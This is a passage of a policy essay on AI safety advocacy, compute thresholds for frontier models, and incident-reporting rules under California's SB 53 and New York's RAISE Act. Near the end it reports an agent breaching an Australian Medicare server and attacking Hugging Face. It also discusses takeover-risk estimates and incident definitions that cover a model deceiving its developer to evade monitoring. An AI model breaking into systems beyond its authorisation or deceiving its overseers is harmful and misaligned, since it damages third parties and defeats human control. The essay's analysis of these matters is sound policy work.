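The formula also poses a problem for Green-Lowe, because if an idea would do harm, *Q* is negative and more advocacy makes things worse. In 2021, Muehlhauser often could not tell whether *Q* was positive, and extra advocates would not have helped him find out.

### Meeting the people who decide

Klein had noticed the shortage of advocates two years earlier. In a 2023 interview with 80,000 Hours, he asked his host, Rob Wiblin, which of the proposals in Congress interested him most. Wiblin mentioned interpretability and transparency, but when Klein asked whose proposal he meant, Wiblin said he did not follow American policy closely enough to know. Klein said this kept happening with friends who feared that AI might kill everyone. They had not heard of Alondra Nelson, who had led work on the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, or of Ted Lieu, a congressman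 active on AI. They had not read the speech in which Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, set out his approach.

Meanwhile, Klein said, policymakers were relying on the people who build the systems. He thought about seven people matter on any issue in Congress, and that campaigners should find out who they are and whom they listen to. Schumer was about to hold a series of forums to educate senators, and Klein would have tried to get the field's best speakers into them. He also warned that publicity doesn't reliably produce laws. Climate change and immigration have had plenty of attention, and he thought heated, polarized argument often makes it harder to pass anything.

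ControlAI, a campaign group, has since briefed UK lawmakers directly. *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (García Martínez, 2025) describes its meetings between late 2024 and mid-May 2025 with members of the House of Commons, the House of Lords and the legislatures of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. Some 80–85% were only somewhat familiar with AI, mostly from using chatbots for simple tasks. A member of the Commons typically has three to five staffers, many of them busy with constituents' problems, so nobody in the office has time to study the subject. Many lawmakers accepted a 45-minute briefing after an unsolicited email, and they liked being able to ask "silly questions". One in three of the lawmakers ControlAI met agreed to publicly support its campaign, which acknowledges the concern that AI poses a risk of human extinction and calls for regulation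 of the most advanced systems. People had told the group at the outset that no lawmaker would sign such a strongly worded statement.

That result is encouraging but limited. The lawmakers had already agreed to a meeting, and signing a statement is much easier for them than voting for a bill that companies oppose. The statement was also far less specific than what ControlAI wants. García Martínez, who posts as leticiagarcia, listed its proposals in reply to a reader: a new regulator, licences for training any model above 10²⁵ FLOP, further licences for large computing clusters and some applications, and a power to ban superintelligent systems. A lawmaker could sign the statement and still reject all of these. The reader, who also spoke to policymakers, said it was becoming much more common to meet some who understood the problem at least a little but were confused about what to do. ControlAI's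 list offers them an answer, though Leicht thought a 10²⁵ FLOP threshold was already unworkable.

### From Plan D to Plan A

The most ambitious version of this diagnosis is *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, published in July 2026 by the head of CeSIA, a French think tank. It argues that "we already know enough to act" and that governments don't act because most of the people who run them have never had a serious conversation about catastrophic risk. The author estimates that this is true of most of the world's 100 to 1,000 most influential policymakers, and wants the field to move people from research into advocacy until the two groups are about equal, or even until advocates outnumber researchers three to one. The author discloses that CeSIA does this kind of advocacy and tells readers to discount the argument accordingly.

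Part of the evidence for this reply is that governments have not adopted even cheap measures, which a shortage of ideas can't easily explain. For example, companies that make DNA to order could screen orders for dangerous sequences. Experts have recommended this for years, and the Trump administration's AI Action Plan mentioned it, but it was still not compulsory when the post appeared.

The evidence about what policymakers believe is weaker. The author searched 1,534 written submissions to a United Nations dialogue on AI and found the word "takeover" in only one, while "cyber" appeared in 518. A reader then used an AI model to search for the idea as well as the word, and found that 108 submissions (7%) raised loss of control or something like it. The author replied that only about nine of the submissions spoke of extinction or human disempowerment. According to the post, 40 members of the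 US Congress had publicly discussed AGI or loss of control, up from "a handful" in early 2023, and the number was doubling about every 5.5 months. These figures are inconsistent. If "a handful" means five, reaching 40 in about 40 months takes three doublings, or one about every 13 months, so the 5.5-month rate could describe at most part of the period.

The author cites Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to show how much political effort might achieve. Greenblatt ranks plans by how hard the world tries to prevent an AI takeover. Plan D, near the bottom and roughly where things stand today, has perhaps ten people inside each company trying to put safety measures in place. Plan A is a strong international agreement with enforcement and a slowdown in AI development. He put the chance of a takeover at about 45% under Plan D and 7% under Plan A, a relative cut of 84%.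 In a footnote, the author adds that Greenblatt now puts the chance under Plan A at about 19%, which makes the cut 58%.

These estimates of takeover risk are one person's judgement. There are no data to check them against, and Greenblatt's own figure for Plan A has nearly tripled. The estimates also describe the two ends of the scale, and a president can rarely move directly from one to the other. *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario that Greenblatt helped write, depends on an agreement between the United States and China by 2029. Anyone who accepts his estimates must still work out how much one more testing law, or a hundred more meetings with officials, would lower the risk.

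The author expects "almost nothing" from one half-hour meeting with a minister's chief of staff. In one well-known experiment, ten-minute doorstep conversations shifted attitudes by only about 0.08 standard deviations. Policymakers need to hear the same thing from several independent people, so funders should stop treating repetition as waste. ControlAI collected its signatures much faster than this would suggest, probably because signing requires so little commitment. The author's pessimism seems about right for deeper commitments.

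### Whether lawmakers have a reason to listen

Greater understanding may not be enough to make politicians act. Leicht argues in *AI Safety Policy Can't Go On Like This* that safety advocates did well in 2023 because they were often the first experts to explain AI to a politician, and could recommend policies at the same time. Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, met many of them, founded a testing institute and held a global summit. Politicians now know more about AI, or think they do, and their staff can look up which side an expert took in the fight over California's SB 1047.

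Leicht finds that advocates have no other way to make politicians care. Voters tell pollsters they like safety rules but rank other issues far higher. Neither party has adopted the issue, although Republicans associate it with Democrats. Advocates can still try to pass something quietly with votes from both parties, but this works only for low-cost measures. Opponents can present most safety rules as harmful to the economy or helpful to China, which gives one party a reason to turn them into a public fight.

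The head of CeSIA cites evidence on both sides. When Gallup asks an open-ended question about the country's most important problem, about 1% of respondents name AI, as Leicht would expect. But a count of 39 members of Congress who had discussed AGI or loss of control included 18 Republicans and 21 Democrats, so the subject does not seem confined to one party. García Martínez likewise found that a British lawmaker's background mattered more than party. Leicht's point about who already knows what may apply mainly to senior politicians in the countries that lead in AI, since most of the people ControlAI met were plainly still learning.

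The draft order that Trump shelved in May 2026, under pressure from Musk, Zuckerberg and Sacks, had backers, which suggests that a draft and backers are not always enough. His change of mind fits the CeSIA author's claim that a president's views are roughly the average of his advisers'. But Musk and Zuckerberg run companies that the administration wants to see succeed, and a think tank cannot get the same influence by asking for more meetings. Leicht's objection therefore holds for costly rules that the industry opposes. It is weaker for measures like DNA screening, which is cheap and appeared in the administration's own plan.

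### Winning the wrong rule

Advocates without leverage will be tempted to ask for whatever they can get. Leicht warns against "poisoned wins", such as state laws that do little about the main danger and give opponents examples of overregulation to use in the next fight. *AI pause/governance advocacy might be net-negative* raises a different worry, that even a successful rule may leave lawmakers less able to deal with loss of control.

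Suppose campaigners who fear loss of control talk to lawmakers only about bioweapons and jailbreaks, the tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards. The lawmakers pass a rule against both. Companies spend billions to comply, remove the dangerous biology from their training data, and go on building more capable models that nobody knows how to control. The campaigners then have to explain that they were worried about loss of control all along. The lawmakers may feel misled, and the companies will resist a new standard after meeting the first. Officials who hear only that AI is a powerful weapon may also start the race that Karnofsky feared.

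The author has since added two notes saying that their views have changed. Readers objected at the time that campaigners can push for modest rules and also talk about extinction. A rule that stops a model from helping to make a pathogen is also worth having, whatever its sponsors believe. The main danger is that a government will think it has dealt with the problem and stop there. Campaigners can make this more likely by being cautious. About ten civil-society groups, most of which had signed a global call for "red lines" on AI, sent a joint submission to an international consultation that named no specific risk because they feared officials would dismiss it. CeSIA spent two weeks deciding whether to sign, then declined and sent its own submission.

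ControlAI's signatures suggest that this caution is often unnecessary, at least in Britain. A bill can also make its purpose clear. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal's AI Risk Evaluation Act would require tests for loss of control and for "scheming", in which a model secretly works against its operators. Lawmakers could pass it without believing in either danger, but a company that addressed only jailbreaks would not comply.

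## Compute thresholds and other ways to decide who is covered

The tests in Hawley and Blumenthal's bill would apply only to an "advanced artificial intelligence system". According to Congress Docket, a website that summarises bills, this means a system trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Any rule for frontier models needs a boundary like this, or its duties would fall on a student training a small model for coursework as well as on OpenAI. A company also needs to know whether it is covered, ideally before it pays for training.

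### Why regulators count operations

Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, gave several reasons for basing thresholds on training compute. Models trained with more compute make fewer errors when they predict text, a pattern described by scaling laws, and models that predict better tend to be able to do more. A developer knows how much compute a run will use before training starts, and a company that rents out the chips can check the amount without seeing the model or its data. Large runs are also expensive, so a high enough threshold does not cover universities and small firms.

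Written as a formula, the rule of thumb for estimating training compute is

C = 6ND

where C is the training compute in FLOP, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The six is a count of the work for each parameter and each token: about two operations to make a prediction, and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameter afterwards. A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens needs

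C = 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, released in July 2024, used more training compute than the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵ operations but less than the American threshold of 10²⁶.

A regulator can also start from the hardware. One Nvidia A100 chip running at full speed for a week performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations, according to Heim and Koessler. At that rate, a developer would need about 41,000 chips to perform 10²⁶ operations in 90 days, and that many would be hard to hide. In practice it would need more, because chips never run at full speed for that long.

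Heim and Koessler estimate that a training run of 10²⁶ operations costs about $70 million and one of 10²⁵ about $7 million. They assumed a chip rental price that they called rather optimistic, and left out staff and all computing beyond the main run. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) uses the high cost of frontier runs to argue for compute-based rules, since only a few companies can afford such runs and each does one or two a year. This argument is fair for a threshold of 10²⁶, but many start-ups can raise $7 million, and the computation a dollar buys has been doubling about every two years.

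### The lines in law and in bills

Legislators have mostly settled on one of two numbers.

| Measure | Date | Who or what is covered | What it triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 | October 2023; revoked January 2025 | Models above 10²⁶ operations, or above 10²³ if trained mainly on biological sequences | Reports to the federal government |
| EU AI Act | In force August 2024 | General-purpose models above 10²⁵ | A presumption of "systemic risk", with testing and security duties |
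| California SB 53 | Enacted September 2025 | Models above 10²⁶, counting later training; more duties for developers with revenue above $500 million | Published safety information and incident reports |
| AI Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938) | Introduced 2025 | Systems above 10²⁶ | Federal testing |
| New York RAISE Act, as first signed | December 2025 | Models above 10²⁶ that cost over $100 million in compute, or models distilled from them for over $5 million | Safety and transparency duties |
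| New York RAISE Act, as amended | 2026; takes effect January 2027 | Models above 10²⁶, counting later training | Safety and transparency duties |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (H.R. 10538) | Introduced September 2026 | Systems at or above 10²⁵, adjusted yearly | A pause on training and release |

An early draft of a Chinese AI law also listed training compute among its criteria for "critical AI", according to Heim and Koessler.

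Similar thresholds can work differently. A European developer whose model is above 10²⁵ can contest the presumption, and the European Commission can designate a model below the threshold if it seems dangerous enough. California has two tiers, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) sets out in full. Training a model above 10²⁶ makes a company a "frontier developer". The company becomes a "large" one, with more duties, if it and its affiliates took in more than $500 million in the previous calendar year.

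A&O Shearman's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* describes New York's original test, which combined a compute threshold with a dollar threshold. At Heim and Koessler's prices, $100 million buys about 1.4 × 10²⁶ operations, so the dollar threshold would have decided whether models near the thresholds were covered, and larger models would have fallen outside the law as chip prices fell. New York then moved closer to California's approach, and its amended threshold counts compute used after the original training run, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

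The developer of a model trained with 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, like the one in the calculation above, would have no duties under California's SB 53 but several in Europe. Under the House ban bill, as The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, describes it, the developer could not train the model at all until a new federal department had its staff and rules in place.

### How a fixed line ages

Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less compute. If the compute needed falls by a factor of *g* each year, a result that took C₀ takes C₀/*g*ᵗ after *t* years. If *g* is 3, a result that took 10²⁶ FLOP takes 10²⁶/9, or about 1.1 × 10²⁵, two years later. If *g* is 6, it takes 10²⁶/36, or about 2.8 × 10²⁴, well below even the European threshold.

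Nobody knows the rate precisely. In 2024 researchers at Epoch AI, an institute that studies trends in AI, estimated that the compute needed for a given level of language-model performance halved about every eight months. Their 95% confidence interval ran from 5 to 14 months. Converted to yearly rates, the central estimate is an improvement of about 2.8 times, and the interval runs from 1.8 to 5.3 times. The effect on a 10²⁶ line varies accordingly:

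| Yearly improvement | Compute needed after two years | Time until 10²⁵ is enough |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8 times | 3.1 × 10²⁵ | 3.9 years |
| 3 times | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 2.1 years |
| 5.3 times | 3.6 × 10²⁴ | 1.4 years |
| 6 times | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 1.3 years |

A sixfold rate is just outside Epoch's interval, but it is still worth including. Epoch's estimate covered the main training run, and much of the progress since that estimate has come from what developers do after the run.

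So a legislature that writes a threshold of 10²⁶ into a statute, intending to cover every model as capable as the largest of that year, may have from a little over one year to almost four before a model trained with a tenth of the compute can match them. Few legislatures revise a technical definition that fast. The calculation applies to average performance, though, and a model that matches an older one on general tests may not be equally good at designing a pathogen.

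### Getting under the line

Compute thresholds become outdated even when no one is trying to avoid the rules. A developer can also keep a capable model below the threshold in several ways, intentionally or not.

After the main training run, developers fine-tune the model on selected examples and use reinforcement learning, which rewards it for good answers. Heim and Koessler advised regulators not to count the compute used for this later training. It usually added about 1% to the total, and about 14% in the largest language-model case they knew of, and measuring it again for every new version would be burdensome. They also cited estimates that such training could improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. If that is right, including it would not have helped much in 2024, because it would barely raise the count even when the model's abilities jumped.

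Counting the compute used for reinforcement learning helps more now, because developers have put much more into it since OpenAI released o1, an early reasoning model, in 2024. Suppose a company spends 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP on the main training run and the same again on reinforcement learning. The total is 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP under California's definition, so the act applies, but only 6 × 10²⁵ under Heim and Koessler's count, so the model would not be covered. California and New York made the better choice, and the EU's recitals go further by also counting the compute used to generate synthetic training data.

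None of these definitions counts the compute used when somebody runs the model. Producing one token takes roughly two operations per parameter, so a model with 400 billion parameters uses about 8 × 10¹³ operations on a 100-token answer and 8 × 10¹⁵ if it reasons for 10,000 tokens first. The second answer may be far better, even though the model's training compute is the same. A regulator that relies on training compute would need to test the model with as much thinking time as a determined user could buy.

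Distillation is harder to deal with. A developer trains a small model on the outputs of a large one, and the small model gains much of the large one's ability. Heim and Koessler had argued that compute is hard to game because, for a given method, using less of it produces a weaker model, but distillation changes the method. Training a distilled model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is below every general threshold in the table, and costs about $4.4 million at Heim and Koessler's prices. Even New York's original act, which had a special clause for distilled models, would have narrowly failed to cover it. Regulators do have one advantage, because somebody had to train the large model first. If they tested that model properly, they know roughly what to look for in models distilled from it.

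A developer could also try to stay under the threshold by splitting up the training. California's definition adds up the original run and later modifications, so a company cannot escape by stopping at 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP and calling the rest an update. The law may leave a gap when two companies are involved. SB 53 defines a frontier developer as someone who has personally used, or intends to use, enough compute to reach the threshold, and the amended New York text, published by the New York State Senate, has almost the same wording. If one company trains a model with 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP and sells it to another, which adds 6 × 10²⁵ more, the result is a frontier model, but under a literal reading neither company is a frontier developer. The wording usefully protects a small firm that downloads a huge open model and adjusts it slightly. A court might reject the literal reading in a case of obvious evasion,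 but a legislature could settle the matter by counting jointly planned training together.

Finally, a company might underreport the compute it used. Cloud providers can check how many chips a customer used and for how long, but this helps little when the developer owns the data centre, as Google does. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* suggests selling the latest chips only to companies that accept oversight. A government would then have a record of who could carry out a large training run, but would still need someone to check what the chips were doing.

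### What the line should decide

In a well-known 2024 criticism of compute thresholds, Sara Hooker, who then led the AI company Cohere's research lab, questioned whether compute is a good indicator of risk and warned that the thresholds could quickly become obsolete. Heim and Koessler replied that her paper lacked nuance about the thresholds' purpose and misdescribed the laws that used them.

They still conceded much of her case. They called compute a "very crude proxy" for risk because three steps separate the two. More compute tends to mean fewer prediction errors, which tend to mean greater capability, which tends to mean more risk. Each link is imperfect. Some abilities appear suddenly as models grow, and on a few tasks larger models have done worse. Whether an ability causes harm also depends on who wants to misuse it and how well defenders are prepared. If each link had a correlation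 of 0.8 (an invented figure) and the errors were independent, the correlation between compute and risk would be 0.8³, or about 0.5.

A measure that weak can still be good enough to decide which models to look at first. Heim and Koessler wanted to use compute as an "initial filter". Models above the threshold would have to undergo tests and a risk assessment, and the results would determine which safeguards they needed. Precautions imposed because of compute alone should end if they prove unnecessary. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) likewise warns against basing high-stakes decisions directly on compute. Other regulators already use thresholds to decide what needs closer assessment. The US Environmental Protection Agency begins some ecological assessments by checking whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration, and the EU requires risk assessments from online platforms with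 at least 45 million monthly users there.

Events since 2024 have supported Hooker's doubts about how long the threshold number would stay useful, because reasoning models and distillation have both weakened the link between training compute and ability. They have weakened the case for using compute as a filter less, because the largest runs still produce many of the most capable models and no other measure is as easy to check before training. But a compute filter can miss a dangerous small model, so a legislature that adopts one needs some other way to cover such models.

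Heim and Koessler thought that stricter requirements should come with higher thresholds, other things being equal. The House ban bill instead attaches the most drastic consequence of any measure in the table to the lowest general threshold. Its supporters could answer that the pause is temporary, and that a 10²⁵ FLOP model built with the methods of 2026 may do what took ten times as much compute a few years ago. That is a reasonable argument for a low threshold, but a low threshold would also pause many models that pose no serious danger. The case for the bill therefore depends on thinking that missing one dangerous model is much worse than delaying many harmless ones.

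### Covering companies instead of models

Dean Ball thinks that compute thresholds will become less useful over time and that governments should choose which companies to regulate. In his interview with Wiblin, he described a proposal, developed with a co-author, to cover companies that spend more than a set amount on research and development. Companies already track this spending for tax purposes. Because it is deductible, he said, they are more likely to overstate it than to hide it.

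He compared the result to bank supervision. A drug regulator approves a finished product, but AI products change so often that approving each version would never end. Bank examiners look at how the whole institution manages risk and send it formal notices of "matters requiring attention". An AI supervisor could do the same for a laboratory's security, testing and internal use of unreleased models. A company could not avoid this supervision by splitting a training run, using more compute to produce answers, or replacing one large model with ten small ones.

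Ball has since joined OpenAI, which such a rule would presumably cover, though he made the proposal before he moved.

For this purpose, research spending is a better measure of a company's size than revenue. A start-up could raise billions of dollars, train one of the world's most capable models and have no sales. California would treat it as a frontier developer but not a large one, so it would not face the heavier duties until the year after its revenue passed $500 million. A spending test would cover it as soon as it started hiring researchers and renting chips.

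The tax argument is less convincing than it looks. Companies overstate research spending because doing so pays, but if crossing the line brought new legal duties, a company just above it would have a reason to classify some of its research as something else. Carmakers and drug companies also spend billions on research, so the law would have to count only AI research, which is harder for an auditor to separate out. A spending test would also miss a small group that distils a dangerous model for $4 million, just as a compute test would.

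A law can use both measures and apply to anyone who crosses either, which would cover the start-up with no sales and the huge training run by a company that does little other research. California's SB 53 instead applies the revenue test only to companies that have already crossed the compute line. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on how to carry out SB 53, lists which companies to cover among the design choices the state still has to make.

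### Testing what a model can do

The most direct approach is to cover models that can do dangerous things. Trump's June order does this for hacking, and *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* does it for superintelligence. Sanders and Casar define superintelligence as AI that matches or exceeds human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Their summary gives no compute figure for the ban. This kind of definition is much closer to what people fear than a count of operations is.

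 A definition of this kind gets much closer to what people fear than a count of operations does.

It is also much harder to apply in advance. Nobody can test a model that does not exist yet, so a company about to start training cannot know whether the finished system will break the law. The ban bill's compute threshold partly makes up for this by stopping large runs before anyone knows what they will produce. A developer may also be able to change a model's score on a particular test without making the model less dangerous. The June order creates a further problem for a company's lawyer because officials set its threshold through a classified process.

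A law could go further and regulate the estimated risk itself, for instance by forbidding any model with more than a stated probability of causing a stated number of deaths. California's SB 53 defines a catastrophe in numbers (more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage, in one incident) but covers any "foreseeable and material" risk of one, without giving a probability. Leaving out the probability is sensible while estimates of it vary so widely.

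### Who moves the line, and which way

If a compute threshold goes out of date within a few years, someone has to update it. Under the House ban bill, the secretary of the new department would adjust it every year. Under S. 2938, the energy secretary could propose another definition, but Congress would have to approve it. The European Commission can amend the EU's threshold itself. In California, the Department of Technology has to recommend changes by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, and the legislature decides whether to make them. An official who can act alone will update the threshold faster, but companies will then need to lobby only one person.

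The official also needs to know what the threshold is for. Suppose it starts at 10²⁶. If it is meant to cover only the largest models, it would have to rise to 1.6 × 10²⁷ after two years, assuming training compute keeps growing about fourfold a year, as it did from 2010 to 2024. If it is meant to cover every model as capable as the ones it first covered, and efficiency improves threefold a year, it would have to fall to 1.1 × 10²⁵ over the same period, making it 144 times lower than the other threshold.

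Heim and Koessler saw reasons to move the compute threshold in either direction. Better efficiency is a reason to lower it, but a lower threshold would cover more small companies, and regulators may learn that models of a given size are less dangerous than they feared. A count adjusted for efficiency, which researchers call "effective compute", would track ability better. But officials would have to agree on how fast efficiency improves, and the difference between threefold and sixfold improvement a year changes the adjusted count by a factor of four over two years.

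California's SB 53 directs the Department of Technology to keep the definition aimed at models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development", which probably means raising the compute threshold. The legislature acknowledged in the same act that models behind the frontier may one day pose a catastrophic risk and that more legislation may then be needed. The department must report every year on whether the definition still fits the frontier, but it does not have to recommend when to start covering models behind the frontier.

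## Reporting requirements

A reporting requirement makes the developers a law covers tell a government or the public about their models, safety tests, plans or accidents. This is the mildest demand such a law can make. People who are unsure what else to ask for often ask for it, because the government gets information it can use later and developers can keep doing nearly everything they did before.

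Sceptics of regulation like it for much the same reason. *California's AI law works by staying narrow*, from the libertarian Reason Foundation, praises the state for choosing disclosure over technical requirements or approval before release. A Carnegie Endowment report by Ziosi and colleagues describes the same law as a way to gather evidence for later policies. Companies' reports can provide that evidence only if they contain useful information and reach someone who can act on it.

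### Order 14110 and the Defense Production Act

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. It gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring reports from companies that were training, or intended to train, models above a very high compute threshold. They had to tell the department about:

- their current and planned training, and how they protected it from attack;
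- who held each model's weights (its trained parameters), and how they guarded them;
- the results of red-team tests, in which people try to make a model do something harmful, and what the company had done to make the model safer.

Until official testing guidance existed, companies had to include in their reports the results of any tests they had run on whether a model could help make biological weapons, find and exploit software flaws, or copy itself. The order did not require them to run those tests. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report each cluster's location and computing power.

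Biden could demand this without a new law because the Defense Production Act of 1950, a Korean War statute, lets the president direct industry for national defence. Section 705 allows the president to collect information from companies, and anyone who wilfully refuses faces a fine of up to $10,000 or a year in prison. To protect trade secrets, a company can ask for confidential treatment, and the government must then keep the information secret unless the president finds that secrecy would harm national defence. Critics argued that Congress had meant the act for producing goods in an emergency, not for supervising software. Trump revoked the order before any court ruled on the question.

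Little is known about what the government collected. The White House announced in January 2024 that it was using the act to compel developers to report, especially on safety tests. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a permanent rule requiring quarterly reports, which it expected to apply to at most 15 companies. It also said it had run a pilot survey earlier that year. The department never published the survey responses or completed the rule. The reports may have been very useful to officials, but nobody outside the government can identify a decision they changed.

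President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, which ended the duty to report. A president could in principle issue a similar order, but the White House would first have to check that section 705 was still in force. Most of the act's powers lapse unless Congress renews them, and the renewal that Biden relied on ran only to September 2025.

### Frameworks that companies write for themselves

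A state statute is harder to revoke. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. The bill requires large frontier developers to publish a "frontier AI framework" that explains how they decide whether a model could cause a catastrophe, how they reduce that risk, how they use outside testers and how they protect unreleased weights. They must review the framework every year and publish any important change, with their reasons, within 30 days.

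Every frontier developer, large or small, must also publish a transparency report when it releases a new model. Smaller developers only have to give basic information: the release date, the languages the model supports and its intended uses. They do not have to address whether the model could help someone make a pathogen. Large developers must also summarize their risk assessments and the results.

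The legislature noted in the act that the major developers had already published frameworks voluntarily, though not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail. The law mainly makes these promises harder to drop. In 2024, a company could quietly abandon a voluntary commitment, but a large developer must now explain the change publicly. The attorney general can also sue it for up to $1 million if it breaks its own framework or makes a materially misleading statement about its compliance.

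However, the threat of a lawsuit gives a company's lawyers a reason to promise very little. A promise to "consider appropriate mitigations" is much harder to break than one that says "we will not release a model that scores above 40% on this test." In its analysis of the bill, a California State Assembly committee acknowledged that it set no particular standards for these disclosures and simply required developers to explain "whether and how" they managed catastrophic risks.

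Ziosi and colleagues set out the argument for letting companies decide what their frameworks contain, which is that companies have most of the technical expertise. That is a good reason for a legislature not to choose the test or the score, but it could still require each framework to name a test, a score and what the company will do if a model exceeds that score. Newsom now wants to go further. The recommendations he released on 18 November would have the state set baseline standards that every AI company must follow, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026).

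Companies can also redact parts of what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must say what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years. Allowing redactions addresses most of the trade-secret objection, but it makes the published document harder to judge. Even with the full version, an official who reads that a model "does not provide meaningful help" with a biological weapon can't verify it without the model, the tests and people who know how to run them.

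Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that the law offers no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement will depend on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Ziosi and colleagues describe the approach, which comes from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), more favorably as "trust but verify". The text of SB 53 supports the criticism more, because it gives officials documents to read and a right to sue but no right to inspect a model. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, included outside audits in his earlier bill, SB 1047, but not in this one. Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (February 2026) reported his prediction that audits could return under the next governor.

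### What developers must report when something goes wrong

Both California and New York require reports of a "critical safety incident", and New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature amended it in 2026, copies California's definition. An event counts if:

1. somebody gets at a frontier model's weights without permission, and death or injury results;
2. a catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm;
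3. the developer loses control of a frontier model, and death or injury results; or
4. a model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

The states differ more in what happens next. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), a law firm's guide to the amended act, explains most of the New York terms in this comparison.

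| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Normal deadline | 15 days after discovering the incident | 72 hours after determining that it occurred, or after learning enough for a reasonable belief that it did |
| Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours, to a suitable authority | The same |
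| Risk from internal use (large developers) | Summary of any assessment every three months, or on a reasonable schedule the developer chooses | The same, but the office must agree to a different schedule |
| Fines | Up to $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, up to $3 million for later ones |
| Power to write detailed rules | Very limited | Broad |
| First annual summary of incidents | Due from January 2027 | Due from January 2028 |

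New York will also require large developers to register with the new office and share its running costs, which gives the office money to hire people who can understand the reports.

California requires every frontier developer to report incidents, but the clause that sets the fines applies only to large ones. A start-up with a dangerous model and revenue below $500 million would break the law by hiding an incident, but could not be fined under that clause. For a company just above that threshold, the maximum fine is 0.2% of annual revenue, so fear of bad publicity probably matters more than the fine.

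### A breach in Canberra

An incident that began in June 2026 tests these rules in practice. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs it from almost 100 pages of official emails and text messages. Early on 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent (a model that carries out tasks by itself) was researching medical spending. It was an internal version without the usual safeguards. After failing to get non-public data from one health agency, it turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and found a way to run commands on the server without a password. It read parts of internal files and created a small test file. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent reached patients' records.

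OpenAI's security team had written an internal report on the incident by 12 August, after a review of "billions" of training and evaluation runs. It emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, on 10 September. Counting from 12 August, the rules apply as follows.

| Rule | Would it have applied? | Deadline if it had |
|---|---|---|
| Order 14110 | No. Trump had revoked it, and it had no separate rule for incidents | None |
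| SB 53, normal rule | In force, but probably not | 27 August |
| SB 53, danger to life | In force, but no | 13 August |
| RAISE Act, normal rule | Not yet in force, and probably not even if it had been | 15 August |
| RAISE Act, danger to life | Not yet in force, and no | 13 August |

The two state laws probably did not require OpenAI to report the incident, because it does not fit their shared definition of a reportable incident. Nobody stole OpenAI's weights, and nobody died or was hurt. Reading some files on a statistics server falls far short of both states' numerical definition of a catastrophe. The fourth part of the incident definition, which covers a model deceiving its developer, is the closest fit. Its exception for tests would not have excused OpenAI, because the evaluation was not designed to provoke deception. But the agent got past Services Australia's defences, and the public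 accounts do not suggest that it deceived OpenAI. A prosecutor would also have to show that the internal model was above the compute threshold.

When an AI agent broke into a government computer, the leading American safety laws probably did not require anyone to report it. Under the state definition, even stealing the weights of the world's most capable model is not a critical safety incident until somebody is hurt. Aviation regulators collect reports of near misses to learn from them before a crash, but three of the four parts of the state definition apply only after harm has occurred.

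There is a reasonable case for a narrow definition. If a broad one caught one run in every million, a billion runs would produce 1,000 reports, and the serious ones might be lost among them. But a legislature could add one category to the narrow definition, such as any case where a model enters someone else's computer system without permission. That category would have covered the Medicare breach, and it is clear enough for an engineer to apply.

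It also matters when the reporting period starts. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'* quotes OpenAI as saying that it spent the time between discovery and notification "validating and investigating the facts". Under California's wording, a company might argue that it had not "discovered" an incident until it finished validating. If OpenAI finished on 9 September, its deadline would have been 24 September and its email would have been two weeks early. The New York text, as published by the State Senate, makes that argument much harder because the 72 hours can also start when a company learns of facts that support a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred.

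Neither law would have shortened the longest delay, which was the almost eight weeks the breach went unnoticed. The delay between OpenAI's internal record and its email was four weeks. The company found the breach only because it went looking after its agents attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, in July. A reporting rule that applies only after a company discovers a breach gives it no reason to look for one, and a careless company may have less to report than a careful one. Requiring companies to monitor agents that can reach the internet, and to keep records of what those agents do, would make the reporting rule much more useful.

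### Who opens the email

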